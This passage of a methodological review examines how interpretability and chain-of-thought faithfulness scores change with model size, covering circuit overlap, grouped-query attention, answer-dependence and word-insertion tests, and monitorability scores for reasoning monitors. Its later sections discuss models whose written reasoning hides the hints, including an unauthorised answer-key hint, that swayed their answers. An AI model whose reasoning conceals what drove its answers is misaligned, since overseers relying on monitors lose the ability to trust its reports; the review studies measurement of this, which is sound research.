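This doesn't contradict the Pythia results, because Tigges and colleagues matched heads across sizes by function rather than by number, and Sheng and Fu varied sparsity, not model size. But a claim that two models share a circuit means little without the matching rule, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

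Low overlap can be just as misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt repeats five words, and the model must produce the word that followed them the first time. The researchers extracted circuits using words from different frequency ranges, with three samples of prompts for each range. Even between circuits from two samples of the same range, the Jaccard index averaged 0.80 in Pythia-70M and only 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits of equal size with those scores would share about 89% and 56% of their connections, respectively.

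These structural differences seemed to have little effect on what the circuits compute. Connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from many interchangeable circuits. They also used small transformers trained to follow two distinct rules to check that their method could detect a real difference.

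If overlap between two searches of the same model falls as models grow, then overlap between models will tend to fall too, even if the mechanism stays the same. Fixed cut-offs ignore this. Mechanistic Validity proposes matching components by role and relative depth, then calculating

overlap = matched components / components in the larger model's circuit

It treats an overlap above 70% as evidence that a circuit is independent of model size, and an overlap below 30% as a sign that the circuit is specific to one size. Matching by role is less strict than matching individual connections, but the highest overlap one could expect may still depend on the model. A fairer test would compare the overlap between two models with the overlap between repeated searches for the circuit in each model.

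One task can involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for different variants of the same task, and these circuits often failed when tested on the other variants. Among 136 pairs of circuits, the median Jaccard index was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other's variant and 0.54 when both did, so overlap was a weak guide to whether two circuits were interchangeable. Running a circuit on new inputs is a better test, but it only works within one model. Researchers cannot insert a circuit from Pythia-160M into Pythia-1.4B, so they have to compare models by the roles of their components or by their activations.

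### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how concentrated a model's circuits are depends more on its type of attention than on its number of parameters. Venkatesh compares three Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

An attention head produces a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each token so far. The matches determine how much of each token's value the head takes in. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, which saves memory. With r query heads per group, the output of query head i is

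output = softmax(QᵢKᵍᵀ / √d) Vᵍ, where g is i/r rounded down

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the width of a head, and r is the number of query heads per key-value head. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. In the 0.5B and 7B models, r is 7.

Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to damage a behaviour by 80%. The tasks were name completion, induction (continuing a random sequence that appeared earlier), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For the facts task, Venkatesh used both the facts each model knew and a shared set that all three models in the family knew.

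| Model | Names | Induction | Facts, own set | Facts, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, induction takes 22 removals in Pythia and six in Qwen2.5, while shared facts take 50 in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh's explanation is that sharing keys and values, as grouped-query attention does, forces the computation through a few bottlenecks. If so, grouped-query attention would make large models easier to analyse, and many deployed models use it or something similar.

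Removals are hard to compare between the two families because removing a key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that depend on it. The five highest-ranked heads for name completion in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 in the same layer, which all share one key-value head. The next table counts query heads instead, assuming that each Qwen2.5 removal disables a whole group.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Share of its 384 heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Share of its 336 query heads |
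|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 | 0.5% | 6 | 1.8% |
| Induction | 22 | 5.7% | up to 36 | up to 10.7% |
| Shared facts | 50 | 13.0% | 6 | 1.8% |

On this count, Pythia has the more concentrated circuit for names and possibly for induction. The induction figure is a maximum because some of the six removals may fall within the same group. A large difference remains only for facts, but Venkatesh tested the two families differently there, giving Pythia plain sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 a question-and-answer format. The shared set contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

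Within Pythia, the trend with model size depends heavily on which facts are used. Circuits seem to become far more concentrated as Pythia grows when each model is tested on the facts it can recall. The number of removals needed falls from 135 to 36, and then to 4 for Pythia-6.9B, which recalls 357 facts. On the shared set of facts, the counts are 135, 50 and 93, which show no steady trend.

Venkatesh attributes the change to the shared facts being easier. Pythia-6.9B's average logit gap was 1.10 on the shared facts and 0.65 on its own set. When the right answer leads by a wider margin, a model can lose more heads before it gets the answer wrong, so part of the count may measure confidence. Qwen2.5's counts are the same for both sets, which Venkatesh interprets as stability, but a count of one cannot fall any further. The same heads and layers also ranked highest on both sets, which is better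 evidence of stability.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the bottleneck for names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Disabling that layer's attention reduced accuracy on facts by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Damage this early may disrupt the model generally. When Xu removed the five selected layer-0 heads from OLMo 1B, accuracy at continuing sequences such as days and months fell by 81 points. Removing five random heads from the same layer reduced it by an average of 58 points.

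General damage would also explain why one key-value head ranks first for both names and facts in each of these Qwen2.5 models. As a control for the name-completion result, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which caused no damage, but this did not test layer 0. Removing other layer-0 heads and measuring the loss on ordinary text would be a better check.

The number of heads that must be removed to break a behaviour differs from the number that carry it out. A computation that passes through 30 heads in sequence can fail when one of them is removed. Punzo et al. and Tigges et al. used a different test, which required a circuit to reproduce a behaviour by itself.

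Some entries in the results are also doubtful. Pythia-160M's entry of "over 20" does not indicate a diffuse induction circuit, because the model has no measurable induction circuit. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's table lists one removal but the text says eight. The paper's claim that fact circuits change abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters rests partly on that figure, though it is also supported by a change in the location of the most important head, from layer 4 to layer 0.

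Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The study covers only three types of circuit and simple facts. Its results show that the Qwen2.5 models fail after fewer removals, but they don't establish that grouped-query attention is the reason or that the models' mechanisms involve fewer heads.

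### Counts, fractions and curves

Circuit size is a sparsity score, as L0 is for SAEs, and researchers state it in several ways.

| Measure | Comparison it allows | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | How much a person would have to examine | Parts that differ in kind or width |
| Fraction of the model | How localised a behaviour is within its model | The number of possible parts |
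| Curve of size against faithfulness | Whether one circuit is smaller at every level of faithfulness | Parts or faithfulness scores that differ in meaning |

Counts and fractions can suggest opposite trends. Bayat Makou and colleagues report these figures for the copying task. The number of connections kept is calculated from the two columns before it. The last column is the KL divergence, and a lower value means a closer match to the full model.

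| Model | Possible connections | Fraction kept | Connections kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 | 0.50 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the fraction falls by a factor of about twelve, while the number of connections grows almost fivefold. The fraction falls partly because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Doubling the number of heads and blocks cuts the fraction to about a quarter if the circuit needs the same number of connections. The 1.74% that Punzo and colleagues reported for Qwen 3 is also such a fraction, so it depends on both the circuit and the size of the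 model's graph.

Parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a model's graph. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so it has only an eighth as many possible connections. Its circuit includes a larger fraction of those connections than Pythia-410M's circuit does, but fewer connections in total.

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, so the larger model's circuit is about 40% smaller whether its size is measured as a count or a fraction. But that circuit matches its model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.50 compared with 0.29 for Pythia-410M. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, and moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. The difference in circuit size could therefore come from the choice of threshold.

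Plotting circuit size against faithfulness avoids relying on one threshold. Suppose a small model needs 10, 20 and 40 heads to reach a faithfulness of 70%, 80% and 90%, and a large model needs 5, 20 and 120. The large model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two are equal at 80%, and the small model has the smaller circuit at 90%. Sheng and Fu saw a similar change in real models, where their training conditions ranked differently by circuit size when they allowed a loss of 0.04 than with 0.08.

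Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, compared an ordinary transformer with one whose weights were mostly zero. They matched the two models on overall prediction loss, then plotted the size of the smallest circuit that reached each of a range of target losses on simple Python tasks, counting nonzero weights in both models. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss, so the conclusion does not depend on the target. Gao and colleagues still call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a day per circuit checking by hand whether three of the circuits made sense.

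Venkatesh also plotted damage against the number of heads removed, and Qwen2.5 reaches 80% much sooner than Pythia. These curves still have the problem of unequal units, because one step along the horizontal axis can disable six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia.

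## Size series on the faithfulness of written reasoning

Because a chain of thought is text in every model, researchers can run the same faithfulness test on a series of model sizes. They don't first have to match components, as they would with circuits, whose parts differ between models. By some scores, written reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow, and by others it becomes more faithful. Most of these scores also depend on accuracy, which tends to rise with size.

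### The same answer with and without reasoning

The best-known size series is in Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled. In one test they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, and in another they put a mistake into one step and let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had probably not determined it.

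"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" used a simpler score for its size series because running both tests at every model size would have taken too much computation. This score, the same-answer rate, is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. A higher rate counts as less faithful. The paper justified the substitution because the rate predicted the results of the two tests, such as how they ranked the tasks. That ranking came from a single model with 175 billion parameters, so it does not show that the rate can replace the tests at other sizes.

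The series ran from 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. On six of them, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, and so counted as the most faithful. On addition problems, the same-answer rate rose with model size and was higher for easier problems. Lanham and colleagues suspect that models below 13 billion parameters cannot yet use written reasoning, while the largest can often answer without it. They conclude that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

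Accuracy limits the values this score can take. If a model is right on a share p of questions without reasoning and a share q with it, the two answers must agree on at least p + q − 1 of the questions. The 175-billion-parameter model got 96% of easy science questions right without reasoning and 96% with it, so its same-answer rate had to be at least 92%, however much it used its reasoning. On algebra problems, it got 28% right without reasoning and 43% with it, so accuracy set no minimum. A model that ignores its reasoning can also get the same score as one that follows its reasoning to an answer it would have given anyway. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent knowledge of how the model reasoned.

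### Favourite letters and known answers

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size series on three open model families. In Pythia DPO, a version of Pythia trained on human preferences, the same-answer rate fell as models grew to 1 billion parameters and then rose, much like the original curve. But the smallest models' answers hardly depended on the questions. In the original version of one benchmark, the correct option is always A, and the 70-million-parameter model scored 100% without reasoning. After the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

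The next table gives their results on a harder set of science questions with four options. For the last column, the options were in one order when the model answered without reasoning and in a different order when it answered with reasoning, so a model that always picks the same letter no longer gives the same answer both times.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different order |
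|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 25.4% | 38.2% | 22.8% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 25.4% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.1% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.1% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

All three Pythia models perform at chance, so the fall from 99.8% to 32.2% reflects a weakening preference for certain letters, not how the models use their reasoning.

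The main correction by Bentham and colleagues divides the same-answer rate by N, which is how often a model picks the same letter when asked twice without reasoning, with the options shuffled in between:

corrected score = same-answer rate / N

A model that always picks A has a same-answer rate and an N of 1, and a model that guesses at random among four options has 0.25 for both, so both models get a corrected score of 1. The correction made the Pythia DPO curve much flatter. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness rose with size from 7 billion parameters up, on both the raw and the corrected score.

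The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74 for a linear fit, compared with 0.025 for the raw score). Bentham and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness. They suggest that capable models may have stored the facts that the reasoning would spell out, and can use them without writing them down.

Part of this relationship may be built into the correction. Suppose a model never uses its reasoning, knows the answers to some four-option questions, and guesses at random on the rest. Two separate guesses agree a quarter of the time, which is also how often one guess is right, so the same-answer rate equals the accuracy. N is 0.25, because shuffling puts a known answer back under the same letter a quarter of the time. The corrected score is then four times the accuracy:

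| Accuracy | Dependence on reasoning | Same-answer rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 85% | none | 0.85 | 3.4 |

These two imaginary models have the same level of the construct but very different scores. In the table of real results, the last column is also close to the accuracy column in every row, as this explanation predicts. Other processes could produce the same pattern, but a researcher could have predicted most of the last column from the accuracies alone.

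### Inserting a word and checking the explanation

A much larger study reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters among those with published sizes. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model to classify a short text or answer a question, and to explain its answer.
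2. Insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and ask again.
3. Record whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

One item presents a text about a teacher warning her students and the statement that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip, and asks how the two relate. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the word. In another item, describing a building as "greyish" also changed the answer, but the explanation did not mention that word.

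An older score counts only how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of impactful words that the explanations mention, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-impactful words that they mention. The phi-CCT is the correlation between a word having an impact and the explanation mentioning it. If k is the number of impactful insertions divided by the number of non-impactful ones, then

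phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

Suppose explanations mention 60% of impactful words and 30% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, k is 1 and the score is 0.3 / √(0.9 × 1.1), or 0.30. If there is one impactful word for every 20 others, k is 0.05 and the score falls to 0.14. On one dataset, 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and at that rate the score would be 0.08.

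The explanations are equally informative in all three cases. Only k changes, and it depends on the inserted words and on how easily they sway the model. If larger models are harder to sway, they will get lower scores for equally good explanations. The correlation also penalises unnecessary mentions more heavily when impactful words are rare, so Qwen2.5-72B appeared more faithful when asked to be concise.

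### What F-AUROC fixes

Siegel and colleagues propose a second score, F-AUROC, that does not depend on k. They ask each instruction-tuned model for explanations using five prompts, which range from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and include one that doesn't specify length. For each prompt, they plot the model's TPR against its FPR. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points and the two corners that represent mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. It ranges from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones.

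With one pair of rates, the area is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. A TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3 give 0.65, whatever the value of k. Suppose the same model, when asked to be concise, mentions 40% of impactful words and 10% of the others. That pair alone also gives 0.65, but the two pairs together give 0.68. A model that ignored the length instruction would stay at 0.65, so F-AUROC partly measures how well a model adjusts its level of detail. If larger models are better at following instructions, some of their advantage could come from this.

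Larger models had a higher F-AUROC within each family, and all the scores rose with accuracy. F-AUROC had the strongest rank correlation with accuracy, which Siegel and colleagues interpret as a sign that it is less noisy.

The value of k still affects the score's precision after k is removed from the formula. If 1.4% of 20,000 insertions change the answer, the TPR is estimated from about 280 cases and the FPR from nearly 20,000. A model whose answers change less often will therefore have a noisier score.

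The kind of word that changes an answer may also depend on the model. A capable model may change its answer mainly when a word alters the meaning, as "exultantly" does, and any sensible explanation would mention that word. A weak model may also react to irrelevant words that no sensible explanation would include. The capable model would then have the higher TPR even if neither model had any insight into its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues raise the related concern that, when a problem has one natural solution, a competent model trained to write plausible explanations may describe its own reasoning correctly by coincidence. They suggest tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, where researchers could check whether the explanation names the route the model took.

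### One construct or two

Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text describes what determined the answer. The same-answer rate concerns causal faithfulness, and the word-insertion test concerns explanatory faithfulness. In half of the insertion study's prompt settings, models answered before they explained, so their explanations could not have influenced the answer but could still describe its causes accurately.

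On this view, the two trends are compatible, because a more capable model may need to write less before answering and may also be better at saying which parts of a question mattered. Similarly, a person who already knows the answer to a sum can explain it correctly without having worked it out.

On another view, the trends do conflict, because both tests are meant to measure faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues define faithful reasoning as reasoning that accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and they use dependence on the text as evidence of it. If both scores measure that property, at most one can correctly show how it changes with size. Higher accuracy could explain the disagreement. It raises the same-answer rate, which counts against a model, and may also raise the share of impactful words that appear in explanations, which counts in its favour.

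Bentham and colleagues treat a strong correlation between a faithfulness score and accuracy as a reason to doubt the score, while Siegel and colleagues take it to suggest a cleaner score. The correlation alone supports neither interpretation, since it would appear whether more accurate models were more faithful or the score was just responding to accuracy.

The distinction between the two constructs is sound, and the explanations written after an answer show that it matters in practice. But the distinction only shows that both trends could be real. Each score's starting point or slope could still change with accuracy. Checking this would require running both tests on the same models and questions, with accuracy held constant.

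### A task with known steps

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured models' causal dependence on their written reasoning, using a task where every correct step is known. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a different valid one and let the model continue. The model follows the edit if its later steps and answer correctly apply the remaining swaps to the altered arrangement, and repairs the edit if it returns to the true sequence.

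Xin tested 25 models and training checkpoints, one of which was a compressed copy of another. In all three families with a series of sizes, larger models followed the edit more often, apart from small differences between training versions. These are the results for the Qwen3 models after post-training:

| Model | Correct steps before the edit | Follows the edit | Follows, if its own earlier steps were correct | Repairs the edit |
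|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits correlated with step accuracy at 0.99. A model that cannot track the boxes also cannot carry an edit forward, so Xin also measured the rate using only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edited point. Among the 12 models that got at least half of these step sequences right, the rate still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80).

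This control accounts for accuracy before the edit but not after it. Suppose two models rely completely on the altered arrangement, but one makes a mistake on 3% of later steps and the other on 0.5%. Over ten more steps, they would follow the edit 74% and 95% of the time, though both depend on the text equally. Accuracy on long problems varied greatly among the models in Xin's control. Base Qwen3-1.7B solved 3% of problems with 24 swaps, and base Qwen3-14B solved 98%.

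A model that ignored the text and tracked the boxes internally would return to the true sequence after an edit, but no model with a reported repair rate did so more than 6% of the time. When models failed to follow an edit, they mostly produced a different wrong sequence or no readable answer. Models of every size may therefore have depended heavily on the written steps, with larger models making fewer mistakes after the edit. Researchers could test this by comparing how often each model follows edits with how often it correctly finishes an unedited solution from the same step.

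The experiment also suggests why results differ between tasks. Without written steps, all 12 of the more capable models were at chance on problems with four or more swaps. On problems with two swaps, accuracy without steps rose from 9% in Qwen3-0.6B to 58% in Qwen3-14B. Xin argues that models depend on their written steps when they cannot do a task internally, and that larger models may stop depending on them for tasks they can do internally. If so, the trend with size would depend on how hard the task is for each model. This fits the addition results of Lanham and colleagues, but Xin tested only one kind of task, on models of up to 14 billion parameters with their longer "thinking" mode turned off.

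### When resisting a mistake counts for or against a model

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour when they insert mistakes into a model's reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school mathematics problems, some with errors such as "9 × 4 = 15". Their robustness score is accuracy after a corrupted opening divided by accuracy after a correct one. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy after arithmetic errors, and larger models lost much less.

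In this study, a model counts as robust if it notices the error and recalculates to get 36. In Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, the same behaviour would count as evidence of post-hoc reasoning, because the answer did not change. But if the model wrote out the correction, its answer may well have depended on its written reasoning.

Dividing by accuracy after a correct opening adjusts for how well each model finishes a sound solution, but not for its skill at detecting errors. Xin's edits are harder to detect because the altered arrangement is valid in itself, and a model could recover only by redoing all the earlier swaps. Larger models can therefore both resist arithmetic errors more often and follow altered arrangements more often.

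### Cues and how often they work

Another group of tests adds a cue to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor prefers a certain answer. A monitor, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. Hase and Potts (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that the monitor's accuracy depends on how often the cues change the answer. One set of cues changed a 120-billion-parameter model's answers 35% of the time, and another set 16% of the time. A monitor that always reported no influence would be right 65% of the time with the first set and 84% with the second.

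Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean:

G-mean = √[TPR × (1 − FPR)]

TPR is now the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. The monitor that always reports no influence has a TPR of 0, so its G-mean is 0 with either set. Like F-AUROC, the G-mean does not depend on the ratio of influenced to uninfluenced answers.

Hase and Potts, whose models included Qwen3 at 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, found that larger models did not start out more faithful but gained more from training that rewards faithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* tested twelve open reasoning models with hints and, by Xin's account, found that training method and model family were better predictors than parameter count of whether a model acknowledged the hint. Neither result matches the steady improvement in the word-insertion study, although all three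 studies test whether the text discloses an influence.

The G-mean does not correct for one effect of accuracy. Cues probably change a model's answer most often on questions it is unsure about, and a more accurate model is unsure about fewer and harder questions. A large model's TPR would then be based on different questions than a small model's.

### Monitorability and the length of reasoning

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In late 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests that other developers have since adopted. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Intervention tests change the input and check whether the monitor can detect the effect on the model's behaviour. Process tests use problems with a limited number of solution paths and check whether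 the monitor can tell which one the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning reveals that the model used a known property of the output.

The usual score is the G-mean squared, or TPR × (1 − FPR). A TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3 give a score of 0.42. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so reasoning that reveals nothing can still score well above zero. If the monitor instead flags 10% of cases at random, it scores only 0.09. The chance baseline therefore depends on how often the monitor flags cases, which could differ between the models whose reasoning it reads.

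An intervention must also change a model's outputs before a monitor can detect its effects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) includes only cases where the intervention changes at least 5% of outputs. This avoids scores based on a handful of examples, but a test may be excluded for a capable model that resists the intervention, so two models' averages can cover different tests. The study followed two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning and found only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability. This is some evidence that the monitorability score does not simply track accuracy, but results from two small models cannot establish a trend with size.

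Reasoning length complicates comparisons too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that longer outputs are often more monitorable, so it compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, at several levels of reasoning effort and at similar output lengths. It also uses separate samples to choose interventions and to score them, because an effect that looks large in one sample may be partly due to chance.

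Suppose two models both score 0.40 on monitorability when they write 500 words and 0.60 when they write 2,000. If the small model usually writes 500 words and the large one 2,000, the large model will score 0.20 higher at their usual lengths, but the two will score the same at equal lengths. Both results are correct. The first shows how well a monitor could oversee the models in normal use, and the second shows whether the large model reveals more in the same amount of text.

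DiffusionGemma, which generates text in blocks, wrote less reasoning than the standard Gemma model on every test but was about as monitorable, so length alone does not determine monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different score, based on whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. Several leading models scored highly. A complete and readable solution would score well even if the model had reached its answer another way, so this score does not measure whether the model depended on the text.

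### Holding accuracy constant

The studies with evidence on size deal with accuracy in different ways.

| Study | Result for larger models | Treatment of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Less faithful above 13B on most tasks | Varies task difficulty, but does not adjust the score |
| Bentham and colleagues | Less faithful in Llama 2 | Corrects for letter preference, then measures the link with accuracy |
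| Siegel and colleagues | More faithful | Reports the link with accuracy, but does not match models on it |
| Xin | More dependent on written steps | Also analyses only problems with correct steps before the edit |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Less affected by most inserted errors | Divides by accuracy after a correct opening |
| Hase and Potts | No more faithful before special training | Removes the effect of how often cues work |

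One way to separate accuracy from faithfulness is to score right and wrong answers independently. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Their counts put the unfaithful share at 23% for chains that led to right answers (185 of 790) and 52% for chains that led to wrong answers (204 of 393). If those two rates stayed the same while accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the overall share of unfaithful chains would fall from 38% to 26%. A chart of that overall share against model size would show an improvement, even though faithfulness had not changed within either group.

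The faithfulness labels may depend on accuracy. The experts could not observe a model's true reasoning, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps, which are more likely in a chain that ends in a wrong answer. More accurate models did not always have fewer unfaithful chains. On algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful chains (26.0% against 22.0%). With an average of about 74 chains per model and subject, that four-point difference in unfaithful chains could easily be due to chance.

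Comparing the models only on questions that both answer correctly would not fully solve the problem either. The small model can answer those questions, so the large model may be able to answer many of them without written reasoning, and the two models would not need their reasoning equally. A closer match would use questions that, across repeated samples, each model usually gets wrong without written reasoning and right with it. The same-answer rate would be close to zero on these questions by design, so researchers would need a different test, such as editing a step or inserting a word.

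## Scores that depend on a human or AI judge

Many interpretability scores need a judge to decide, for example, whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint or whether a description fits an SAE latent. The judge may be a person, a language model or a list of search patterns, and it is part of the measuring instrument. If the judge treats model families differently, it causes differential item functioning (DIF).

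The score that a judge gives a model can be written as

score = η + s + d + ε

Here η is the model's true level, s is the judge's general leniency, d is any extra leniency towards that model, and ε is random error. When one judge scores two models, s cancels from the difference between their scores, but d does not. With only one judge, a researcher cannot tell d from η. A second judge can show that d differs between judges, but not which judge is right.

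### Three classifiers and twelve models

For *Lie to Me*, Young gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. For five hints, Young added text to the question that presented this answer as a Stanford professor's belief, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, part of the question's metadata, the grading program's expected answer, or information from unauthorised access to the answer key. For the sixth, Young moved the wrong answer to position A. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched from its original answer to the hinted one. The five text hints had this effect in 10,276 cases.

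In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on those same cases to see how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- A list of 38 search patterns, for phrases such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%.
- A pipeline gave 82.6%. It used the same patterns, then a majority vote of three language models on the cases without a match.
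- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, gave 69.7%.

Several of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both totals.

| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline minus Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 / 37 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 7.7 |
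| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 / 5.1 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32 / 32 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 / 11 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 / 37 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 / 10 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 / 27 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 / 3 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
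| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 / 9 | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 / 7 | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% | 23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 / 32 | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | −2.6 |

Young measured agreement between the pipeline and Sonnet with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

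The pipeline and Sonnet agreed least on the professor hint, where the pipeline counted 97% of cases as faithful and Sonnet counted 54%. They gave the same verdict on 56.5% of cases, but independent verdicts at those rates would match 53.7% of the time, so κ is only 0.06. The highest κ was 0.42, for the hint about the grading program.

The two classifiers disagreed almost entirely in one direction. The pipeline alone counted 883 cases as faithful, and Sonnet alone counted two. With overall rates so far apart, κ could not have been higher than about 0.06, so the observed value of 0.06 doesn't imply near-random disagreement. The classifiers behaved like one test with a lenient and a strict cut-off. On the grading hint, by contrast, the overall rates differed by only 2.9 points, but the verdicts differed on 19% of cases because disagreements in each direction mostly cancelled out in the totals.

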